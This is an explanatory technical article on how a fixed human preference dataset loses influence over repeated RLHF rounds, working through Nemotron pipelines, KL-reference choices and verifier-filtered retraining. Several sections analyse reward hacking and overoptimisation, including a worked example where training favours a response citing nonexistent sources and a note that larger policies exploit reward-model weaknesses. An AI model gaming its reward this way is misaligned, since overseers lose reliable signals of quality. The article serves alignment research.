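# How a fixed set of human preference data loses its hold when it is reused over many training rounds

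## What does it mean to reuse a human preference dataset, and what can be diluted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between its responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to those choices and use it to score many more responses than the annotators could read. They then use the scores to train the language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the central early case and adds that production systems rarely stop after a single pass.

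Human choices are the expensive part, so many developers collect them once, or rarely, and use the second model in place of people the rest of the time. Reusing a human preference dataset means letting one fixed set of human choices keep determining what training rewards, over many passes and sometimes over several generations of models. A common worry is that the machine-made labels dilute the human ones. That worry is hard to assess because "dilute" can refer to at least four quantities, which don't all change together.

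### The objects involved

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$. The *human preference dataset* consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each pair is labeled with the response a person judged better. The *reward model* assigns a numerical score $r(x,y)$ to a prompt and response. Developers train it on the human preference dataset so that its scores predict which response people choose.

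The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three people in four would choose A. If the annotator chose A, the training loss on that pair is $-\ln 0.75$, or about 0.29. If the annotator chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference. The reward model can score any text, but the human data constrain its scores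 only for the sort of response that annotators saw.

Next, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. With no other constraint, training would pull the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however strange. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

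The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in units called nats, how far one policy's distribution has moved from another's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the responses A and B from before are the only two possible, and the reference policy produces each half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9. The trained policy then produces A 90% of the time, although the predicted preference for A was 75%, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.37 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A rise to about 60,000 to one. Training amplifies a mistaken score gap just as much as a correct one.

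A *round* is one cycle of sampling responses from the policy, labelling them and training the policy on the labels. A *synthetic label* is a score or choice that a model gives in place of a person. A *frozen reward model* is one that labels later rounds without being retrained. For example, *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the developers of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a large reasoning model, trained a reward model on a fixed preference dataset and froze it before starting reinforcement learning. The alternative is a *refresh*, which means collecting new human comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Meta that does this with each new version of a social chat model.

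### Nemotron-4 340B, a hybrid pipeline from 2024

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using a small set of human data to support a much larger synthetic one. It reports that aligning the model took about 20,000 human-annotated items. Half were used for supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example responses. The other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, was used for the reward model and preference training. Synthetic data made up over 98% of the alignment data.

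NVIDIA first trained a reward model on HelpSteer2. The model predicts five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and its reward is their weighted sum, so it is not a Bradley-Terry model. The engineers had found that this form was better at telling helpfulness from length. A language model then wrote most of the prompts, and several intermediate models wrote responses to them. Where a prompt had a checkable answer, as in school mathematics, the answer key or a program determined which response won.

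Most prompts had no such answer. For these, a general-purpose language model picked the winner in the early datasets, and the reward model did in the later ones. The reward model replaced the language model because it was right on 87% of the hardest chat pairs in RewardBench, a public test, compared with 54% for the language model.

The policy then trained on the results, in a first preference stage that used 160,000 pairs and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning step. The next stage used 300,000 pairs and a variant in which the policy learns to match both the size and direction of the reward model's score gap. NVIDIA ran that variant three times, each time using the previous checkpoint as both starting point and reference policy. In a slower outer loop, the aligned model from one iteration generated the training data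 for the next, while HelpSteer2 stayed the same throughout.

The reported counts are roughly right. The mixture had 800,000 code examples, 200,000 general dialogues and two preference sets totalling 460,000 pairs. That makes 1.46 million examples, of which the 20,000 human-annotated ones are 1.4%. But more than half of the total is code, which has little to do with human preferences. Compared with the 460,000 preference pairs alone, HelpSteer2's 10,000 items come to about 2%. The mixture also included some outside datasets with their own human annotation, so the true number of human-annotated examples is a bit higher than 20,000.

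How often the reward model was used is more informative than either percentage. Its scores ranked most of the preference pairs, removed weak dialogues from the fine-tuning data, and selected the DPO pairs whose winning response was good enough to imitate. All three decisions relied on ten thousand human-annotated items.

### The same arrangement in 2025 and 2026

The same company's later Nemotron 3 family shows current practice. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model for the smallest member learned from the human dataset HelpSteer3, a subset of user votes from the public comparison site LMArena, and a synthetic blend of safety examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these, which holds 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The responses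 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

The reward model here is *generative*, meaning that it is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores them. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. During its own training, it loses one point for each point of difference between any of these numbers and the dataset's value, and ten points if it breaks the output format.

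At each step of policy training, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, drawn from the same prompts used to train the reward model. The engineers arrange the 16 responses in a ring and compare each with its neighbour, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every possible pair. The reward model judges each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias towards the response that comes first. A response's basic reward is its average score across its two pairs. Each step therefore produces 2,048 pairs and 4,096 machine judgements. After 20 steps, the reward model has compared more pairs than HelpSteer3 contains. If all of the roughly 140,000 votes in the LMArena collection are added to the human total, the reward model passes that total at about step 89.

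Successive models have also reused the same human comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused both the dataset and the reward-model recipe. For the next size up in the main family, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists HelpSteer3 and the LMArena subset again, along with "some more recently collected human preference data", so the data was partly refreshed, by an unstated amount.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes several RLHF iterations for the largest model. Between iterations, engineers looked for weaknesses in the policy and curated data to address them. They could redirect the reward model without retraining it by giving it different written principles. The same document warns that as policies grow larger and more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it is smaller than the policy.

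### The human share of the labels

The simplest meaning of dilution is a fraction. With $H$ human comparisons and $S$ synthetic labels a round, the human share of all labels after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{H}{H + St}$$

If a dataset starts with 10,000 human comparisons and gains 200,000 synthetic labels each round, the human share of the labels is 4.8% after one round, 2.4% after two, 1.0% after five (10,000 of 1,010,000) and 0.1% after fifty. As long as $H$ stays fixed, the share must approach zero as the rounds continue.

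Anyone with the dataset sizes can compute this number, which is probably why it is the one developers publish. It means little by itself, partly because it depends on what counts as a label. In the Nemotron 3 case, the counts of pairs and judgements differ by a factor of two. A more serious defect is that it counts synthetic labels as if they were independent of the human ones. In the example, all one million synthetic labels come from a reward model that learned from the 10,000 human comparisons.

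*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the training of OLMo 3, an open model. Its developers made preference pairs by taking the "chosen" response from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the "rejected" one from a weak model, Qwen3-0.6B. They added 125,000 pairs in which a GPT model picked the better response. The human share of these labels is 0%, and their only link to human preference data is a distant one, through whatever OpenAI used to train the GPT model. This arrangement has almost nothing in common with one in which the human share is 1%, even though the percentages are close.

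### Information about human judgement

Labels can also lose information about what people prefer. Information theory has an exact measure for this, mutual information: the number of bits by which knowing the labels reduces one's uncertainty about human judgement. It also has a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let $J$ be human judgement, $D$ the human preference dataset and $L$ the synthetic labels. If a program computes $L$ from $D$ without consulting people again, then

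$$I(J;L) \le I(J;D)$$

Repeated scoring and copying cannot add information about people to the labels that was not in the starting material. If the 10,000 comparisons include no medical questions, a million synthetic labels on medical answers will all reflect the reward model's guess.

Copying usually loses information as well. Suppose that people choose either response of a pair equally often, and that a reward model matches the human choice 75% of the time. Each of its labels then carries about 0.19 bits of information about that choice, out of a possible 1. Now suppose that a second model reproduces the first model's labels 90% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It matches the human choice in $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$, or 70%, of cases, and its labels carry about 0.12 bits, so one step of imitation loses more than a third of the information.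 Such steps are common, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that training a reward model on another model's labels is a form of distillation, or imitation.

The theorem's upper limit is the information in the dataset and the pretrained weights combined, not in the dataset alone. The reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, began as Qwen3-235B, a language model that had already trained on a vast amount of human writing and had presumably learned a good deal about what people like. Answer keys and unit tests also add information, though more about correctness than taste.

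A limit on the information in the human data also doesn't limit how good the policy gets. Dong and colleagues cite several experiments in which a reward model was trained on the old human data, and a policy trained for further rounds on that model's labels did better than a policy trained directly on the data. They conjecture that a model that judges responses generalises better than a model that writes them. If that's right, the human data already contained the information, and relabelling applied it to responses that the policy actually produces.

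Mutual information can be estimated in a production pipeline, though not measured directly, by testing the reward model on human choices it never trained on. Subtracting the model's average log loss on those choices, in bits, from 1, the loss of a coin flip, gives a lower bound on the bits per comparison that its scores carry about human choice, for pairs like the ones tested.

### The influence of the human data

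The influence of a human preference dataset is how much the final policy would change if the data had been different. Measuring it properly would require running the whole pipeline twice, changing only the dataset, and comparing the two final policies by their KL divergence or by how often judges can tell their responses apart.

Human choices can determine what the policy is trained towards even when they are a small share of the data. If all 10,000 choices were reversed, the reward model that best fits them would be the old one with its sign flipped, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences. This is exact if the model's last layer is linear, but a generative reward model with strong tendencies from pretraining would reverse less cleanly. All million synthetic labels would reverse too, so the policy would train towards everything it previously trained away from. The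 human share is 1% in both runs. By round fifty it would be 0.1%, and reversing the choices would have the same effect.

Realistic differences are smaller, and perhaps more worrying because nobody would notice them. If one vendor's annotators lean slightly towards a confident tone when two responses are otherwise equal, the reward model learns a small bonus for confidence, and every synthetic label includes it. Training then amplifies this preference, in the same way that it turned three in four into nine in ten, and could make a confident tone a settled trait of the policy.

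The human data has less influence when preference labels come from a source that doesn't depend on it. In the early Nemotron-4 datasets, a general-purpose language model chose the preferred responses, and its choices would have been the same whatever HelpSteer2 contained. Producing more labels with the reward model doesn't reduce the human data's influence.

Direct measurements of the human data's influence are rare because few people will pay for a whole extra training run as a comparison. The closest evidence comes from ablations and swaps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People annotated data only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, and language models did much of the labelling even there. The human labels were still used to choose which version of the reward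 model to keep, to find its errors, and to provide worked examples in the labelling models' prompts. Liu and colleagues say that their ablations confirm the importance of the human annotation. This is decent evidence that a small share of human data can have a large influence, but it concerns reward models and does not follow the effect through to a policy.

Lee and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that had learned from human labels, and another with a reward model that had learned from the labels of PaLM 2, a Google language model. In direct comparisons, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with machine labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. The source of the labels may still matter, because two policies can win equally often and write quite different things. The policies differed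 on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of responses as harmless for the policy trained with machine labels and 76% for the one trained with human labels.

### Agreement on current outputs

The *agreement rate* is the share of response pairs on which the reward model and human judges choose the same response. Lee and colleagues compute it in the obvious way, by scoring 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch and taking the average. For a policy that changes from round to round, the definition has to name the round:

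$$A_t = \Pr_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_t}\big[\text{reward model's choice} = \text{human choice}\big]$$

The subscript $t$ matters most because the pairs are new each time, even though the reward model may be frozen and the judges may be the same people. Lee and colleagues call the result "staleness": the reward model learned from samples of the initial policy, and the policy's outputs drift further from those samples as training goes on. In an Anthropic training run cited by Dong and colleagues, the policy drifted so far that the average ratio between its probability for a response and the starting policy's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

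Published agreement figures mostly measure agreement on held-out pairs from the original dataset. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a *gold reward model*, a larger reward model that stands in for human judges in experiments. This model matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but the paper is unusually careful to add that the figure does not establish agreement with people on what a policy writes after optimisation. The same question arises in production with HelpSteer3. Its annotators compared responses from 2024 models, and reward models trained on the dataset later scored the outputs of models from late 2025 and 2026.

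Measuring how often the scores match human preferences takes people, but not many. Researchers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have several judges choose between them without seeing the scores, and count how often the choices and scores agree. If the true rate is 70%, 400 pairs are enough to estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points and detect a large fall. The target is below 100% because people disagree with one another. The annotators of HelpSteer3 look very consistent (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Wang and colleagues computed that after discarding outlying annotations and dropping the samples with the widest disagreement.

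People who worry about dilution usually care about *anchoring*, the degree to which human judgement determines what training rewards. For example, the longer response in the original pairs is often the more complete one, so annotators choose it and the reward model learns to add points for length. Some rounds later, the policy writes at length about everything, and much of the extra text is padding. People who compare two current responses now choose the shorter one, but the reward model still favours the longer. The information in the human data hasn't changed, and its influence is as strong as ever, since a dataset without the length pattern would have produced a different policy. But anchoring has weakened, because training now rewards the opposite of what people want on current pairs. This is *overoptimisation*, training that keeps raising the reward model's score while quality as people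 judge it stalls or falls.

Agreement ranks above influence because it is the only one of the four quantities that bears directly on whether the next update moves the policy in a direction that people would choose. The human share can fall to a tenth of a percent without reducing the influence of the human data, and agreement can collapse even while that influence remains. But agreement has a real weakness as a measure of anchoring, because labels can match human judgement without depending on it. An off-the-shelf judge that never saw a project's human data might happen to match people on 80% of current pairs, yet its labels would not change if people changed their minds. This is a reason to keep measuring agreement instead of trusting an old figure.

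## Why does using the same reward model again move the policy further each round?

Reusing a frozen reward model moves the policy further each round if the KL penalty measures distance from the policy that the previous round produced. The reward model gives a response the same score in round five as in round one, so each round pushes the policy in the same direction with the same strength. Many pipelines measure distance this way, including NVIDIA's three successive preference passes for Nemotron-4 340B. If every round instead measures from the original policy, a second round adds nothing once the first has fully converged.

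### One round, solved exactly

Take a single prompt, and call the starting policy $\pi_0$. With $\pi_0$ as the reference policy, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective $J(\pi)$ is the reweighted version of $\pi_0$ described earlier:

$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A short calculation shows why. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective cancels the $\pi_0$ terms and leaves

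$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi_1$ is the only maximiser.

The result is easier to read as odds. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_1(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')} \cdot e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta}$$

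One round multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their score gap and on $\beta$. The factor is the same however common the responses were before the round.

### Many rounds

Now run a second round with the same reward model and the same $\beta$, but with $\pi_1$ as the reference policy. The same derivation gives $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 e^{r/\beta}$, and since $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, the exponents add. After $k$ rounds,

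$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)/\beta}$$

This is exactly the policy that a single round would produce from $\pi_0$ with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove this as a theorem and identify the procedure as policy mirror descent, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The effective penalty therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on $\beta$. To keep four rounds with a moving reference from taking the policy further than one round would, a developer has to multiply $\beta$ by four.

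If the reference instead stays at $\pi_0$, round two has the same reward model, reference and $\beta$ as round one. The objective doesn't depend on the policy that training starts from, so its maximiser is still $\pi_1$. If round one reached $\pi_1$, later rounds leave the policy unchanged.

The penalty in a moving-reference pipeline limits each step but not the sum of the steps. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why they always use the original model as their reference. They note that using the last round's policy instead amounts to optimising the reward with no KL penalty, because the accumulated updates let the reward estimates dominate the final policy.

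### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt. A is adequate, B is better, and C looks thorough but cites sources that don't exist. At first, the policy produces A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. People who checked the citations would score them 0, 1 and −1, so the reward model is right about A and B and badly wrong about C.

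With $\beta = 1$, one round multiplies the three probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, or 1, 2.72 and 7.39. That turns 70, 29 and 1 into 70, 78.8 and 7.4. Dividing by their total of 156.2 gives 45%, 50% and 5%. With a moving reference, the next round does the same to those new numbers, and so on:

| Round | A | B | C | Reward model's average score | Average human score | Agreement rate | KL from $\pi_0$ (nats) |
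|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 83% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 49% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 1.32 | 0.17 | 13% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.30 | 2% | 2.68 |

The agreement rate here covers pairs of different responses drawn from the current policy, and assumes that people always choose the response they would score higher. The reward model and people agree on A against B and disagree on any pair that includes C. At the start nearly all pairs are A against B, but by round four most are B against C. This change in the pairs lowers agreement from 95% to 2%, even though neither the reward model nor the people have changed their scores.

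Round one adds 21 percentage points to B's share and 4 to C's, and people are happier with the result. Round two brings almost no further improvement, and by round four the policy is worse than it was before round one. The reward model's score rises in every round, so a developer who watched only that score would think all four rounds had succeeded.

It's possible to say exactly when the improvement stops. Write $a = k/\beta$ for the total push so far, and let it vary smoothly. If $h$ is the human score, then

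$$\frac{d}{da}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_a}(h, r)$$

The average human score rises as long as the human and reward-model scores have a positive covariance over the policy's current responses. For the reward model's own average score, the right-hand side becomes the variance of $r$, which is never negative, so the expected reward can't fall along this path, as Shu and colleagues observe. In the example, the covariance reaches zero at $a \approx 1.57$, between the endpoints of the first and second rounds, and the human score peaks there at about 0.50. A single round with $\beta \approx 0.64$ would have reached this peak.

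At that peak, the reward model is still right on 67% of pairs, but further training on its scores does harm. This agreement rate counts every pair equally, while the covariance also depends on the size of the score gaps, which are large for pairs that include C. An agreement rate above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that the next round will help.

The KL column is also easy to misread. Each round moves the policy between 0.15 and 0.18 nats from the previous round's policy. Those four steps add up to 0.66 nats, but the final policy is 2.68 nats from where it started because KL divergence isn't additive across steps. A training log that reports only the KL divergence from the current reference policy will miss most of the movement.

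The original data would have done little to prevent this. If annotators compared pairs sampled from the starting policy, only 2% of those pairs would have contained C. A reward model that got every comparison with C wrong would still match people's preferences on 95% of pairs of different responses, far above the roughly 70% accuracy that Bradley-Terry reward models reach in practice, according to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). A held-out test on the original pairs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

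### Where real training differs

The example assumes that each round finds the exact maximiser. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on a limited number of samples, and usually stops short of it. With a fixed reference, a second round can therefore still move the policy, because the first one hadn't finished. With a moving reference, $k$ real rounds may move the policy less far than the formula implies, or to a different place. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the same $\beta/k$ equivalence, but found in actual runs that weakening the penalty did not reproduce the effect of resetting the reference. The formula describes the direction of the push and how it accumulates, but not where a particular run will end.

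Repeated rounds also make C more likely to be sampled at all. If the policy writes 64 responses to the prompt and all of them come from $\pi_0$, C has only a 47% chance of appearing even once. If the policy instead writes 16 responses in each of four rounds, with an exact update after each round, C is almost certain to appear, because each update makes it more common. Shu and colleagues prove a general version of this and present it as an advantage of repeated rounds. They study tasks with checkable answers, where a high score nearly always means a correct solution and the goal is to find rare high-scoring responses. But the proof only requires that these responses score higher than the rest, so it applies equally to a rare response that the reward model overrates.

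The analysis also shows that exact training can't create a response that $\pi_0$ gives zero probability, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. This gives little protection in practice, because a language model normally gives almost every string some tiny probability, and the exponential can eventually make up for any starting probability above zero, however small. In the example, C would still take over if it started with a probability of one in a million, but it would overtake B about nine rounds later.

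The example also assumes a convenient error, a single large mistake on a rare response. Real reward models make many errors of different sizes and in both directions. Underrating a rare good response does less damage because the policy merely fails to learn it, whereas training makes overrated responses more common. But if the overrated responses were only slightly overrated, or were still about as good as B, the human score would level off instead of collapsing. And if there were only three responses, 10,000 comparisons would include about 200 with C, enough to teach the reward model that C is bad. The example is realistic only if C stands for a type of response that is rare across many prompts and shares enough features with good responses for the reward model to mistake it for one.

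Real policies can also move much further. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 nats between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters. These are separate models, not one model before and after training, but the figure gives an idea of how large the divergence gets when a response is hundreds of words long. Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the responses that matter.

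### The case for a fixed reference

The main argument for keeping $\pi_0$ is that the reward model is reliable only near it. Ye and colleagues describe a learned preference model as only "locally" accurate because, when trained on comparisons of the initial model's responses, it judges similar responses well but often judges others poorly. They interpret the strength of the penalty as reflecting how much one believes the preference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the same reason for penalising distance from the policy that generated the training data, and adds that the reference policy might also be one already known to be safe.

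A fixed reference also comes with a guarantee that no number of rounds can wear away. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a short proof. The exact solution $\pi^*$ maximises the objective, so it must do at least as well as the reference policy itself, which pays no penalty. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

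In the three-response example, scores run from 0 to 2 and $\beta$ is 1, so with a fixed reference the policy can never get more than 2 nats from $\pi_0$, and it stops at 0.15. With a moving reference, the same bound limits only how far each round moves the policy from the previous one, and by round four the policy is 2.68 nats from $\pi_0$.

With a fixed reference, the policy in the example stops changing after round one, with a human score of 0.46 and an agreement rate of 83%. That is close to the best this reward model could have achieved at any penalty, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that C is a problem.

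### The case for a moving reference

The fixed reference looks much worse if the reward model is right. Suppose the reward model had scored C correctly, at −1. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the policy would reach a human score of 0.53 and stay there, giving the merely adequate answer 47% of the time. With a moving reference, it would reach 0.96 after four rounds. The penalty limits departures from $\pi_0$ whether they are good or bad.

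This stall shows up in long reinforcement learning runs for reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training continues, and that policy updates shrink. This follows from the derivation, because at $\pi_1$ the penalty exactly cancels the gain from any small change in the policy. The paper's remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser. The KL penalty stays in place between resets because it stabilises training and preserves variety in the policy's outputs.

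*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a game-theoretic reason for moving the reference policy between rounds. It treats preference training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the response that wins the comparison. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. A KL penalty makes the equilibrium easier to compute but shifts it towards the reference policy, so the reference has to move if training is to reach the equilibrium of the original game. The method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats the process, which removes the shift in the limit.

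That argument is sound, but the equilibrium depends on the judge that decides the comparisons. If the judge is a frozen model with the scores in the example, the equilibrium is a policy that always answers with C. How much a moving reference helps depends on whether the judge stays accurate far from $\pi_0$. A program that checks a final answer mostly stays accurate there, but a reward model trained on one batch of human comparisons may not, so the case for moving its reference is weaker.

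### Between the two

The choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) derives a method whose target in each round mixes the original policy with the current one:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}\, e^{A/\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage*, how much better a response scores than the policy's average for that prompt. Subtracting that average has no effect after rescaling, so $r$ can replace $A$ when the reward model is frozen. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the fixed reference, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the moving one.

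When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the push no longer grows without limit. If the policy after round $t$ is $\pi_0 e^{c_t r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1, then $c_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)c_t + 1$, which approaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. However long it ran, exact training would therefore approach the same policy that two rounds with a moving reference produce. In the example, that policy has a human score of 0.47 and an agreement rate of 49%, so the mixture limits the push but doesn't guarantee a good policy. Someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the right values depend on undiscovered errors in the reward model.

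The reference also determines how long an error lasts after someone fixes it. If the reward model changes between rounds, a moving reference adds up all of its versions:

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k)/\beta}$$

With a fixed reference, the policy depends only on the latest version of the reward model. Suppose people discover the fake citations after round three, and the reward model scores C correctly from then on. One more round with a moving reference reduces C from 38% to 8%, still eight times its original share. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, the exact solution reduces it to 0.2%. Yet the moving-reference policy has the higher average human score, 0.80 against 0.53, because it also keeps three rounds of correct training on B. Going back to $\pi_0$ after a refresh, as some iterated pipelines do, discards the accumulated improvements along with the errors.

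## After many rounds, whose judgement does the model end up with?

If the same outside judge scores every round, the policy ends up with that judge's preferences, including its mistakes. If the policy scores its own responses, it ends up with a stronger version of the preferences it started with. Mixing the original data back in each round leaves the policy with a compromise between the preferences in that data and the judge's. More rounds bring the policy closer to what people want only if the judge's preferences already match theirs.

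The three-response example from the previous section shows how much the results of these loops differ. Response A is adequate, people prefer B, and C cites sources that don't exist but gets the reward model's highest score. The table gives the mix of responses that each loop approaches if training is exact, $\beta = 1$ and the rounds never stop. "Original data" means responses from the starting policy.

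| Loop | A | B | C | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before any training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Frozen reward model, moving reference | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Policy as its own judge | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Frozen reward model, 50% original data each round | 40% | 23% | 37% | −0.14 |
| Frozen reward model, 80% original data each round | 63% | 33% | 4% | 0.29 |
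| People judging every round, moving reference | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

### A fixed outside judge

Generative models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to get worse, which is known as model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an imperfect outside judge, which they call a verifier, can prevent this. They prove their results for linear regression, where the model is a list of estimated coefficients $\hat\theta$ used to predict a number $y$ from inputs $x$, and the true coefficients are $\theta^*$.

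Each round has three steps. The current model generates synthetic data points, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model learns only from the accepted points. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a point when

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes it stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The verifier only ever answers yes or no, so the model never sees $\theta_c$ directly. It gets there anyway. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. For a suitable choice of inputs, there is a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

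$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2 \left( \frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0} \right)$$

Here $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n_j$ is the number of accepted samples per input direction in round $j$. The bound limits the distance to $\theta_c$, the verifier's estimate, and doesn't involve $\theta^*$.

The first term is what remains of the starting model. With $\rho = 0.8$, ten rounds multiply the squared distance by $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.0115. Ignoring sampling noise, about 11% of the starting distance remains after ten rounds and about 1% after twenty. The second term is the sampling noise. For this $\rho$, it levels off at about $2.2\,p\sigma^2/n$ if every round accepts the same number of samples $n$. It disappears only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing.

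A simple example shows why filtering has this effect. Suppose a model draws numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and each round re-estimates only the curve's mean. The true mean is 0.4, but the model starts at 1 because it saw too little real data. The verifier accepts numbers between −2 and 2, which removes more of the curve's upper tail than its lower tail, so the accepted numbers average 0.72. With large batches, the next three rounds give 0.53, 0.40 and 0.31. The estimate almost exactly matches the true mean in round three, but then keeps falling towards 0, the middle of the accepted range. A stricter verifier that accepted only −1 to 1 would move the estimate to 0 faster.

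Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases, and this is the middle one. An unbiased verifier ($\theta_c = \theta^*$) keeps improving the model until it reaches the truth. A mildly biased verifier helps at first because it removes noise, but then the improvement stalls or reverses. A strongly biased verifier leaves the model worse than it started. They regard mild bias as the realistic case, which seems right for reward models too.

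The regression experiment ran for 60 rounds with a verifier whose centre was a distance of 1 from the truth, while the sample size grew from 100 to 5,500. The estimates converged on the verifier's centre, and faster when the verifier was stricter. With the centre at the truth, filtered retraining beat unfiltered retraining throughout.

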